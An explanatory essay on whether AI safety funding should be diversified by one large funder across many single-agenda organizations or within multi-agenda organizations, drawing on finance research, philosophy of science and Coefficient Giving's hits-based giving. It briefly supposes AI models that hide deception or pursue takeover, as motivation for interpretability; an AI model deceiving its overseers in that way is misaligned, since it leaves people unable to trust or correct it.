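# Funder-level diversification as an alternative to diversified AI safety organizations

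## What does it mean to diversify at the funder rather than inside the organization?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm. Some of it happens at AI companies and universities, and a good deal happens at independent non-profits that depend on grants. Nobody yet knows which lines of research will succeed, so the field needs to pursue several. Under funder-level diversification, a philanthropic funder supports many organizations with different ideas, so that no organization has to diversify on its own. The alternative is for each organization to pursue several ideas at once. The choice matters in practice because one funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), is much larger than the rest.

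### Research agendas, and why informed people disagree about them

A research agenda is a connected programme of research based on one idea about how AI could be made safe. Arb Research, a small research firm, sorts the dozens of existing agendas every year, and its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* groups about 800 links by agenda. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the review surveys the field without assessing which agendas are good.

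Interpretability researchers, for example, take a trained model apart and try to work out what computation each part performs, so that they could detect problems such as deception that never shows in its answers. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In one approach, called debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, on the theory that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Learning theorists try to explain mathematically how training shapes a model, so that developers can predict its behaviour in untested situations.

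Experts can't simply work out which of these approaches is best, partly because they are making guesses about machines that don't exist yet. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, traced much of the disagreement to one assumption about how similar advanced AI will be to today's AI. Researchers who expect a close resemblance run experiments on current systems, while others try to derive safety properties from first principles or look for different designs altogether. Experiments on current models can't fully settle the dispute, because it is about how closely those models resemble their successors.

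People also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three meanings of "alignment", the field's usual word for getting AI systems to behave as they should: AI that reliably does its task, AI that does not worsen social problems, and AI that does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. These aims can conflict. For example, a researcher who worries about misinformation wants language models to hallucinate less, meaning to make fewer false statements with confidence. A researcher who worries about an AI takeover may object to that work because it makes models more competent, and so more dangerous as adversaries. Two people can therefore accept every experimental result and still want to fund different agendas.

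Asking many experts does not solve the problem. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to score areas of technical research from a list of 105. The researchers scored areas on importance and on tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring real progress. Only 53 responded, and 52 of them gave at least one area 4 or more out of 5 on both counts, so almost all saw something worth funding. But the top-ranked area, which concerns how new abilities emerge as models grow, received only three ratings for importance and four for tractability, far too few to guide a budget.

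Respondents to the survey rated a deep understanding of models' inner workings as highly important but unachievable with $10 million in two years. An interpretability agenda can therefore look like a poor bet to a funder who wants quick results but a decent one to a funder with more money and patience.

The field's leaders also disagree. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers that 59 of them gave in February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential risk. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. Memos that attendees wrote for the summit show that they also disagree about how well alignment is going and whether handing alignment research to AI systems is a real strategy or merely a hope. One commenter complained that the organizers had drawn their guests largely from a single intellectual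 cluster. If that is right, opinions across the field vary even more than these sources show.

Even if a funder backs every existing agenda, the one that works may not be among them. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* summarizes an older poll in which alignment researchers generally did not think existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

### Two ways to hold the same ten bets

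A single-agenda organization puts nearly all its effort into one research agenda, so for a funder it is a single-bet grantee. Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment, is a fairly pure example. A multi-agenda organization runs several agendas under one management. Resolution, a new non-profit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute are setting up, intends to be one. A handful of research directors will run their own areas with substantial autonomy, and all of them will report to one head, Geoffrey Irving.

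Whether an organization counts as single-agenda or diversified depends on how finely the field is divided. An organization that works only on interpretability has one agenda under a coarse classification but perhaps half a dozen under Arb Research's, which has separate entries for reverse-engineering a model's circuits, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, and detecting lies, among others. A workable test is whether most of the staff would lose the reason for their work if the organization's central idea turned out to be wrong. If they would, it is a single-agenda organization, however many projects it lists.

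Suppose ten agendas deserve support and the total budget is fixed. One funder could pay for ten organizations with one agenda each, or the same ten agendas could be split among three organizations, with three or four in each. The research might be identical at first. The table shows how the two arrangements differ.

| | Ten single-agenda organizations under one funder | Three multi-agenda organizations |
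|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the mix of agendas? | The funder's grantmakers | The head of each organization |
| Who directs the work within an agenda? | The organization's own leaders | A research director who answers to the head |
| Who bears a failure? | The whole organization, which may shrink or close | One team; the other agendas carry on |
| Who moves the money afterwards? | The funder, mostly when a grant comes up for renewal | The head, within the existing budget |
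| Who moves the people afterwards? | Nobody; they look for new jobs | The head, by reassigning them |

Diversifying at the funder can support the same spread of ideas as diversifying inside an organization, but different people bear the consequences when an idea fails. If one of the ten agendas turns out to be a dead end in its second year, the funder loses a tenth of its portfolio, a small setback because it expected some agendas to fail. The single-agenda organization ends, or nearly ends. Its founders have to admit that their idea has failed, the funder has to decline to renew, and a team that has learned to work together breaks up. In a multi-agenda organization, the director loses some pride, but the staff can start on a neighbouring agenda without changing employer.

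A funder can spread its own bets and also fund an organization that does the same, as the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is doing. In September 2026 its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported a $160 million grant to Resolution, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Resolution will hold several bets of its own. This narrows the question from which arrangement is better to whether an organization still gains anything from hedging when its funder already hedges.

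### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell and Good Ventures. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Good Ventures is the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started in 2011. Coefficient Giving began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs, which was set up to think more broadly about where to give. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, began funding AI safety in 2015, and became an independent organization in 2017.

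Coefficient Giving has an unusual relationship with its main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz. It recommends grants but does not ultimately control the couple's money, though they mostly defer to its staff, according to its chief executive (Berger (2024), *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). In the very early days, the approval process was an email to Tuna. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history the organization worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures."

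Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 as it moved towards working for several donors. It turned its internal programmes into funds that other philanthropists can join alongside Good Ventures, for which it had by then directed over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures had already supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, by its own count. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million of a total of over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

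Those numbers cover every cause the organization supports, from malaria to farm animals, and they make its AI safety funding look more diversified than it is. At the time of the name change, outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of it went to global health. The organization's AI safety funding probably still comes mostly from one couple's fortune.

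It also gives far more to AI safety than any other funder. It gave $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder on the list.

In the table above, "the funder's grantmakers" choose the mix. Grantmakers find, investigate and recommend grants, and at Coefficient Giving they make much of the choice individually. Coefficient Giving reported in September 2026 that, since a recent reform, a typical grant in its AI work needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The portfolio is therefore the result of many decisions, each made by a few people, within budgets and priorities that the leadership sets.

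Coefficient Giving sees itself as holding a portfolio. In the 2025 letter, Berger, its chief executive, describes its approach to AI as "spreading our bets" and says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. He also warns that funders with their own strategy can come to treat grantees almost as subcontractors. Two years earlier, he had written that its grantees and staff disagreed profoundly among themselves about how likely AI catastrophe is, what form it might take and how to prevent it. Because these are the funder's descriptions of itself, they are good evidence of what it intends but weak evidence of how widely it spreads its money.

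### The argument in its plainest form

The idea of a portfolio for the whole field is older than most of the organizations in it. Krakovna argued in 2017 that if different teams worked from different assumptions, at least some of them were more likely to be right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization in California, was doing controversial theoretical work, but she thought the work was valuable to the field even for people who doubted it, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She wanted grantmakers to keep diversifying, and suggested they might use a lottery to choose among proposals that had passed a quality check.

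The argument for funder-level diversification is that nobody knows which agenda will work, so somebody should back several, and a large funder can do this across the whole field. Each grantee can then commit everything to one agenda, because the funder also backs others.

Both camps want to spread bets across several approaches, but they disagree about whether the funder or a single organization should hold the portfolio. Uncertainty about which approach will work isn't enough to show that it should be the funder. The founders of Resolution write that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed individually, yet they conclude that the portfolio belongs inside one organization, largely because they expect the different lines of research to help each other.

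Four things have to be true for the funder to be the right holder.

The first requirement is tolerance of failure, because most of the long shots in a portfolio will fail. The funder has to expect this and keep funding new ones. Researchers have to be willing to join organizations that will probably not achieve their goals.

The organizations a funder supports must also be able to fail for different reasons. If ten organizations all assume that advanced AI will work much like today's models, one surprise about its design could make all ten fail, leaving the funder with something closer to one bet than ten.

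A single-agenda organization also needs secure funding, because it has nothing else to offer if its funder loses interest or runs out of money, and it cannot use income from other work to cover a lean year. The FTX Future Fund, for example, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in late 2022. Berger recalls grantees who had made decisions based on promised money that never arrived.

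Finally, someone outside the organization has to distinguish slow research agendas from failed ones for years, with the organization's own staff as the main source of information. The initial funding decision can be quick. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. Deciding in the fourth year whether such an institute deserves another $10 million requires knowledge that nobody could have had when the first grant was approved.

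## Why might a funder's portfolio let each organization specialize?

### When the arrangement makes no difference

The ten agendas could be placed in ten organizations or in three. If each agenda gets the same people and money either way, and a team works equally well whoever employs it, the two arrangements have the same chance of producing a success.

To see why, write p₁, p₂ and so on up to p₁₀ for the agendas' chances of success, and assume for now that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is

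(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

and the chance of at least one success is 1 minus that product. Putting four agendas in one organization is like putting brackets around four of the terms, which leaves the product as it was. The tie doesn't even depend on independence, because the same teams would fail together under either arrangement, though correlated bets do lower the chance that any of them succeeds.

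Working on several agendas raises an organization's own chance of having at least one success. If every agenda has a 10% chance, an organization with one agenda has a 10% chance of a success, while an organization with four has a 34% chance. Its head and staff therefore have a good reason to hedge, but their hedging doesn't benefit a funder who pays for all ten agendas.

### How much focus would have to add

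The case for specialization therefore depends on an agenda being more likely to succeed in an organization that does nothing else. Researchers who spend years on one idea may understand it more deeply than researchers who keep changing projects. A leader with one agenda may have a clearer idea of whom to hire and which projects to refuse. Staff may spend less time negotiating over money and computing power with teams whose results they never use. An agenda may also need a minimum number of researchers to make much progress, because with fewer, for instance, nobody has time to build the tools that everyone needs.

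The need for critical mass is a reason to prefer single-agenda organizations only if hedging splits researchers into smaller teams. An organization of thirty researchers can put ten on each of three agendas, which gives the same team sizes as three specialized organizations of ten. But an organization of ten that hedges across three agendas has teams of three or four. If similar organizations hedge across the same agendas, each agenda may have plenty of researchers in total, but in teams that are all too small.

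Suppose each of ten independent agendas has a 10% chance of success when it has its own organization. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If splitting effort cuts each agenda's chance to 4%, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. These numbers are illustrative, and a smaller loss of focus would have a much smaller effect.

| Chance of success for each agenda | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
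|---|---|
| 12% | 72% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 9% | 61% |
| 7% | 52% |
| 4% | 34% |

A funder could get the same 34% from four focused agendas with a 10% chance each, so in the 4% case, hedging lowers the field's chance of success as much as losing six of its ten agendas would. But if agendas help each other when they share an organization, each agenda's chance might rise to 12%, as in another row of the table, and the multi-agenda organizations would do better. Which arrangement is better depends on the effect of focus, and the arithmetic can't show how large that effect is, or even whether it is positive.

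### Shareholders can diversify for themselves

Financial economists have argued for more than half a century about a similar question, whether a company helps its shareholders by buying unrelated businesses to steady its profits. Levy and Sarnat (1970), in *Diversification, portfolio analysis and the uneasy case for conglomerate mergers*, challenged the idea that it does. Suppose an umbrella maker buys an ice-cream maker so that its profits depend less on the weather. Any shareholder who wanted that protection could already have bought shares in both companies.

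Economists call this homemade diversification. The argument assumes perfect capital markets, and the finance text *Web–Appendix H* explains that it doesn't cover mergers with synergies, such as savings in combined operating costs. That exception matters for AI safety because the founders of Resolution expect their lines of research to help each other.

Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, suggested that managers build conglomerates shareholders don't need in order to protect themselves. A shareholder who owns stock in fifty companies can absorb the failure of one, but a manager can't spread the risk to their job and professional reputation in the same way. Amihud and Lev tested the idea in two ways and found the data consistent with it. Their study has since been questioned, and Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998) re-examined its assumptions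 and method in *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*.

In AI safety, the funder is like a shareholder and the head of an organization is like a manager. A head who takes on three more agendas raises the organization's chance of a success from 10% to 34% without raising the field's chance. The head may sincerely believe the extra agendas are good for AI safety, but a funder should still expect organizations to hedge more than the funder would like.

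### The rise and fall of the conglomerate discount

If hedging inside a company wastes focus, diversified companies should be worth less than the sum of their parts. Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, tested this by estimating what each business inside a diversified company would be worth on its own, using the market values of single-business companies in the same industry. They added up the estimates and compared the total with the company's actual value. Between 1986 and 1991, diversified companies were worth an average of 13% to 15% less than the sum of their parts. The loss was smaller when the businesses were in related industries. They attributed part of the loss to overinvestment and businesses subsidizing one another.

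Later work has removed most of the support that figure gave to single-agenda organizations, so citing it in their favor would be a mistake.

The first problem is that companies choose to diversify, often because their original business is in trouble. *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, a working paper by Campa and Kedia (1999), examined 4,152 companies from 1978 to 1996 and found a discount of 13% or 14%, depending on the measure, which is close to Berger and Ofek's. But companies that later diversified were already trading at a median discount of 7% when they had only one business. Controlling for each company's fixed characteristics cut the discount on companies that diversified from between 10% and 13% to 4% or 5%. The published version (Campa and Kedia, 2002) used three methods to correct for companies' choice to diversify. The discount shrank under all three, and sometimes it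 became a premium.

In *Does Diversification Cause the "Diversification Discount"?*, Villalonga (2004) drew on a sample of 8,937 companies. She compared those that diversified with single-business companies that had been about equally likely to do so, judging by observable characteristics, and the discount in the diversified companies' value disappeared. Her comparison rests on only 167 cases of diversification, because she excluded companies that had just changed how they reported their businesses. In *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, Graham, Lemmon and Wolf found that the apparent loss also arose because many of the businesses conglomerates bought were already trading at a discount.

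However, *Does diversification destroy value?*, by Lamont and Polk, looked at changes that companies had not chosen. When investment levels in two industries drift apart, a company that already operates in both becomes more varied without buying anything. Lamont and Polk found that such companies lost value. Villalonga replied that they had measured how different a company's businesses are from each other, not how diversified the company is.

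Hund, Monk and Tice (2024) made the simplest and most damaging criticism in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*. Diversified companies tend to be large and old, while the single-business companies that Berger and Ofek's method compares them with tend to be small and young, and are on average a fifteenth of the size. Investors pay more per dollar of sales for small companies, so the method produces a discount even if diversification has no effect. In one example, a company with $400 million in sales looks 10.7% undervalued because it is compared with companies half its size. Large single-business companies showed nearly the same "discount". When Hund and colleagues also adjusted for size and age, the difference in value between diversified and single-business companies was about zero.

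They also applied Villalonga's matching method to a much larger sample, where it barely changed the discount. So the critics agree that diversification does not destroy value on average but disagree about why it once seemed to.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, Villalonga (2004) replaced companies' own descriptions of their businesses with census records of every location where they operated. The same companies that showed a discount in the usual data now showed a premium. She offered two explanations, that companies group their activities in ways that make them look like poor performers, and that investors penalize unrelated diversification but reward related diversification. AI safety agendas are closely related compared with products like umbrellas and ice cream, so if her second explanation applies to them at all, it slightly favours multi-agenda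 organizations.

The evidence from companies therefore gives little support to the idea that focus itself makes an organization more valuable. The argument from homemade diversification still holds, because it never depended on the discount. But it shows only that a diversified owner doesn't need each company to hedge, not that hedging does harm.

### Where grants differ from shares

A share price combines the judgement of many investors, and a shareholder can look it up for free. Grant-funded organizations have no share price, so a funder that wants to know whether an interpretability organization is worth more than it was last year has to find out for itself, at some expense, and may get it wrong. Without share prices, nobody could repeat Berger and Ofek's study using AI safety organizations.

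A funder also cannot sell its position in a non-profit, because nobody owns shares in one. If it loses faith in the organization, it can stop paying but gets nothing back. The organization may close when a major funder leaves, whereas a company carries on under a new owner when a shareholder sells.

Shareholders also choose among companies that already exist, but there may not be a single-agenda organization for every agenda a funder wants to support. If nobody wants to run one, the funder may have to find a founder or ask an existing organization to take the agenda on. A company that moves money between its own divisions can also sometimes use knowledge that outside investors lack.

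The most serious difference concerns the staff. A researcher who spends three years on a mathematical theory that turns out to be useless for alignment may have learned things that few other employers want. She can't reduce that risk by splitting her career among ten organizations. Amihud and Lev treated managers' attempts to escape this sort of risk as a perk paid for by shareholders. *Bankruptcy Risk, Firm-specific Managerial Human Capital, and Diversification* (1992) instead models a manager whose skills are worth most at one company. In that model, diversification is an efficient way to reward her because it makes bankruptcy less likely and so protects the value of her skills. This can hold even if she doesn't mind risk and the owners can see everything she does.

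According to *Risk Reduction Through Acquisitions* (2006), people have less incentive to invest in skills or relationships specific to one firm when that investment is risky. This is a further problem for specialization, because depth was supposed to be one of its main benefits. If researchers think their organization may close in two years, they may avoid the deep, narrow expertise that the funder hoped to get from a single-agenda organization. A funder could compensate them with higher salaries, longer grants or money to live on between jobs, but any comparison with an organization that can move them to another project should include that cost.

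### Specialists in a diverse community

Philosophers of science have a version of the argument that doesn't rely on markets. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how scientists should divide themselves between two methods when everyone agrees that one is better. He imagined a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Each chemist has a better chance with X-ray photographs than with building models, so they all reasonably choose X-rays, and nobody tries building models. In the story, only model-building would have worked, and the chemists still haven't found the structure.

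How far the community should split depends on how a method's chance of success grows as more people work on it. Kitcher first considered methods for which the earliest recruits add the most. If n people work on such a method, its chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

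n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and the rest should work on the worse one. (If n comes out at N or more, everyone should use the better method.)

Suppose there are 20 researchers, the better method could reach a 50% chance of success, the worse one could reach 30%, and k is 0.1. The formula puts about 13 people on the better method and 7 on the other. Their combined chance is 51%, compared with 43% if all 20 choose the better method. The two chances can be added because Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that at most one method can work.

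This result can reverse when methods need a critical mass of people. Kitcher's other formula describes methods that progress slowly until enough people have joined, then quickly, then slowly again as useful work runs out. A method's chance of success is p(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of people on the method divided by the number it can fully use. If each method in the example can fully use 24 people, putting all 20 on the better one gives a 46% chance of success, while putting ten on each gives 30%. If each can fully use only eight, ten on each is enough for both, and the combined chance is 80%.

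A funder needs to know how many capable researchers there are before it decides how many agendas to back. If the field has only enough people for four agendas, spreading them over ten can lower the chance that any of them succeeds, even if each agenda has its own organization.

Neglected agendas are also hard to start because they need a critical mass of researchers. One researcher who leaves a popular method for an unpopular one may achieve almost nothing alone, so nobody switches first. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A founder with a grant for ten salaries can do something similar, which is a good reason for a funder to support organizations rather than only individuals. The head of a multi-agenda organization can also move a group, so this doesn't favour either specialized or diversified organizations.

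Kitcher argues that a scientific community can be balanced even if its individual scientists aren't. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought geology was better off with them than it would have been if everyone had followed the evidence of the day. A funder can create this balance deliberately by paying stubborn people who disagree with one another, none of whom has to doubt their own agenda or accommodate anyone else's.

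Kitcher's model is very idealized. His scientists know each method's chance of success and can recognize a correct answer. AI safety researchers can't do either reliably. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a research project critical of Kitcher's model, instead assumes that scientists discover approaches only by exploring and that nobody knows their value at first. That fits AI safety better. A fixed list of ten agendas with known chances of success also looks rather artificial, because some of the best agendas may not exist yet.

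*Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* reviews several models and concludes that much of the benefit of dividing research comes from differences among the researchers. Ten organizations whose founders trained in the same place and share the same assumptions may therefore be less diverse than they appear.

### Who has argued for many focused organizations?

Hobbhahn (2023) wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* soon after starting one, Apollo Research, and admitted that this made him biased. His main argument was that talent was going unused, and his secondary argument was that more organizations would spread the field's bets. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs, depending on how high an employer set the bar. He had no solid method for this and relied on his own hiring round and on seeing people he thought well of get rejected elsewhere.

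Hobbhahn reasoned that if that many good people had nowhere to work, the field would lose very little by starting new organizations, even if more than half of them failed. Staff at the failed organizations would gain experience and could look for work at the ones that survived. He suggested that funders advertise a starter package for groups of up to five people, with $100,000 to $300,000 per person to cover about a year of research. He also argued for spreading funding across groups because it is hard to predict which researchers will matter most, and existing organizations might not grow fast enough.

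Hobbhahn wrote this for the conditions of 2023, when the FTX collapse had recently reduced the available funding and he estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave several times his estimate of the combined annual giving of the field's main funders. His claim that little is lost when an organization fails also depends on good researchers being out of work. Once they can easily find jobs, a new organization has to take some of them from other safety work.

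Hobbhahn's argument also supports having many organizations more than it supports having each one pursue a single agenda. He thought a new group didn't need a great agenda of its own and could spend its first year or so replicating other people's work or extending their agendas, which would give more people jobs and training. But ten organizations that all extend the same popular agenda do little to diversify a funder's portfolio.

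*Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) came closer to the argument for a funder's portfolio. The May 2023 memo lists points for discussion, with only brief support for each. Kidd wanted the field to pursue agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", so that they would not all fail for the same reason. He also thought alignment organizations should stay small and focused, because an organization that outgrows its ability to manage research dilutes its vision. One of his examples was Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that he said had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. The example is evidence that growing quickly is hard, but it doesn't show that a small organization does worse with two agendas than with one.

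Kidd thought the scarcest people were research leads, who can take responsibility for a theory of what might go wrong and of how their research would help. Engineers and other contributors to work under them are easier to find or train. On this view, each new lead lets the field pursue another agenda in parallel.

Someone who can lead research can't necessarily run an organization, and Hobbhahn suspected that people who can do both are rare. This is a problem for funder-level diversification. Ten single-agenda organizations need ten such people, or ten pairs who work well together, while three multi-agenda organizations need only three, plus research directors who don't have to find an office or hire an accountant.

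### When the argument goes through

The comparison fits into one inequality. Suppose that a budget can pay for F agendas in separate organizations, each with a chance f of success, or for S agendas in shared organizations, each with a chance s. If the agendas are independent, the separate organizations have the better chance of at least one success when

1 − (1 − f)^F > 1 − (1 − s)^S

A funder may well be able to support fewer agendas in separate organizations than in shared ones, because each separate organization has to pay for its own management, accounts and recruitment. Suppose that each focused agenda has a 10% chance of success and each shared agenda has an 8% chance. Ten shared agendas then have a 57% chance of at least one success. Eight focused agendas have the same chance, to the nearest percentage point, but seven have only 52%. So if separate overheads use up the money for three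 agendas out of ten, the funder should prefer the shared organizations, even though focus improves each agenda's chance of success.

The full argument for letting the funder hold the portfolio goes through if all of the following are true:

1. Focus raises an agenda's chance of success by enough to outweigh the extra overheads of separate organizations and any help that agendas would give each other inside a shared one.
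2. There are enough researchers to take each agenda past its critical mass and enough founders to run the organizations. If there aren't, the funder should back fewer agendas.
3. The funder really does back a range of agendas, including some that its own staff think are unlikely to work. A specialist can't rely on hedging that nobody is doing.
4. The agendas can fail for different reasons.
5. The funder keeps paying for slow agendas, and keeps backing new long shots after failures.
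6. The funder can tell slow agendas from dead ones, even without a market price.
7. Researchers will accept the risk to their careers, or the funder can compensate them for it at a cost smaller than the gain from focus.

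## What does hits-based giving ask of a funder and its grantees?

A funder can hold a portfolio of single-agenda organizations only if it keeps backing long shots after most of them fail. Coefficient Giving calls this policy hits-based giving. A few very large successes can make up for the failures, so it funds work that will probably fail. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, described the policy in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy.

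### The case for funding probable failures

Karnofsky started from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He compared two imaginary $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally promising. He was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

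Much of the essay describes habits a funder would have to give up, which Karnofsky called anti-principles. He thought a rule was probably a bad one if it would systematically discourage the biggest successes imaginable. Requiring strong evidence would do this, because good evidence usually takes years of well-funded work, and an idea that already has it probably has other funders too. Karnofsky also rejected seeking a high chance of success, deferring to experts and avoiding controversy. He thought it was a bad sign if no expert agreed with the funder, but that the funder had to be willing to take sides when experts disagreed.

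One of the less comfortable anti-principles is that Karnofsky didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because that requirement would push staff towards grants that are easy to explain. Another is that he refused to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. He lived with friends who shared his interest in giving effectively, and he argued that the organization would miss too many good ideas if it refused their advice. Staff had to disclose such ties and look for counterarguments, but he accepted that they would sometimes recommend grants that their friends loved and few other people liked. Friends tend to share assumptions, which is awkward for a funder whose portfolio is supposed to cover the whole field.

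In place of these safeguards, Karnofsky relied mostly on well-informed people. He wanted the staff member who knew a cause best to make most decisions about it, because a compromise among many people might be reasonable but would rarely be extraordinary. He also preferred to give strong leaders money with few or no conditions, rather than pay unremarkable organizations to carry out the funder's plans. The founder of a single-agenda organization, with an unusual idea that few others appreciate, is close to his ideal grantee.

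### Three successes and an unknown number of failures

Karnofsky gave three historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that helped start the Green Revolution, the rise in crop yields that many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on changing the legal profession, though they could not predict whether they would succeed. He chose these cases for the size of their effects, without judging whether the effects were good.

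A funder can learn little from three successes unless it knows how many similar projects failed. Karnofsky raised this problem of survivorship bias in a footnote. He replied that he hadn't picked the examples from a huge number of possibilities, because each donor would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This helps a little, since it suggests that there weren't hundreds of other donors who failed at the same task. But these issues came to his attention because somebody had succeeded, and his reply doesn't account for the issues on which a short list of donors spent money and nothing happened.

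Karnofsky also compared philanthropy with venture capital, in which investors buy stakes in young companies and hope that a few big winners will cover the losses. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reported that almost two thirds of venture financings over a decade lost money, while fewer than 4% returned at least ten times the investment. According to Thought Economics, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) found that about 55% of startups funded between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss and about 6% were large winners.

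Venture returns are very uneven, but most venture investors don't see nine in ten of their investments fail. Hits also have to be enormous to make up for the failures on their own. If 4% of equal-sized investments return exactly ten times their cost, they return only 40% of the total invested. If 95% of a funder's equal-sized grants achieve nothing, the rest must do, on average, twenty times as much good as safe grants of the same size to match a portfolio of safe grants.

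Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has become more interested in grants with moderate risk. In a 2025 essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review, he wrote that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe, with quick feedback, or very risky, with a huge upside. He now thinks policy advocacy and scientific research, which fall in between, can compete with both.

The comparison with venture capital has another weakness. Kerr and colleagues point out that a few investors often decide whether a new company continues, and that these investors' incentives and coordination problems affect the decision before the idea has been tested in a market. An AI safety agenda may never be tested in a market, so if its main funder wrongly gives up on it, there may be no customers whose demand would reveal the mistake.

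### The current version asks more of grantees

Coefficient Giving published a revised explanation in late 2025, which Klemin (2025) announced in the *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* alongside the organization's new name. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the Green Revolution, the pill and the example of the two grants, and replaces the conservative legal movement with the polio vaccine. But the funder now expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good.

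It also demands more from applicants. Coefficient Giving still doesn't require strong evidence or consensus, but it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and results that an outsider can recognize. If its staff aren't sure what success would look like, they don't fund the project.

A small group that wants to develop a new mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals can't honestly promise to make AI safer within three years. But it can name a theorem it will try to prove, a prediction about trained models that should follow from the theory, and a result that would persuade it to stop. The group can therefore meet the requirement without strong evidence that its agenda will work. However, it may be tempted to choose problems because they produce something to show by the renewal date. A group that can't yet say what a good result would look like will probably have to find another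 funder, even if its idea is excellent.

Coefficient Giving also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. Correcting for optimism matters most for long shots. If the risky grant in Karnofsky's example has a 4% chance of success instead of 10%, it prevents 200 deaths in expectation, less than half the original estimate. Taking the same six percentage points off the safe grant's chance of success still leaves 470 deaths prevented in expectation. A speculative single-agenda organization should therefore expect funders to discount its claims, and its best case needs to be large enough that the grant is still worth making after the discount.

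The preference for people with strong track records could disadvantage new founders. Coefficient Giving says that past performance has been one of its most consistent guides to future results, though it also counts evidence of insight as well as execution. One counterexample is its 2019 grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, now a large training programme for AI safety researchers. According to Berger's 2025 letter for Coefficient Giving, MATS was then a side project by some students, with five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff.

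The funder takes on obligations too. Its staff write down the odds that a grant will succeed and check those forecasts later, so they can notice their own optimism. The policy also allows multi-year grants, so that organizations can hire with confidence, and sometimes grants larger than the grantee requested. Berger warns in his letter that growth and new donors will tempt the funder to become more cautious. If it does become more cautious, speculative agendas will probably lose funding first.

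### Why would a risk-neutral funder spread its money?

A risk-neutral funder cares only about the expected amount of good its grants do, so it is indifferent between a safe grant and a gamble with the same expected value. It therefore has no need to diversify as shareholders do, to steady their income. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that his organization aimed to be risk neutral, because a funder that does no good faces no special penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving's current version likewise concludes that philanthropists should maximize expected impact and not simply hedge.

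A hits-based funder won't back a second agenda just to make its results less variable, so the argument for funder-level diversification must rest on some other reason.

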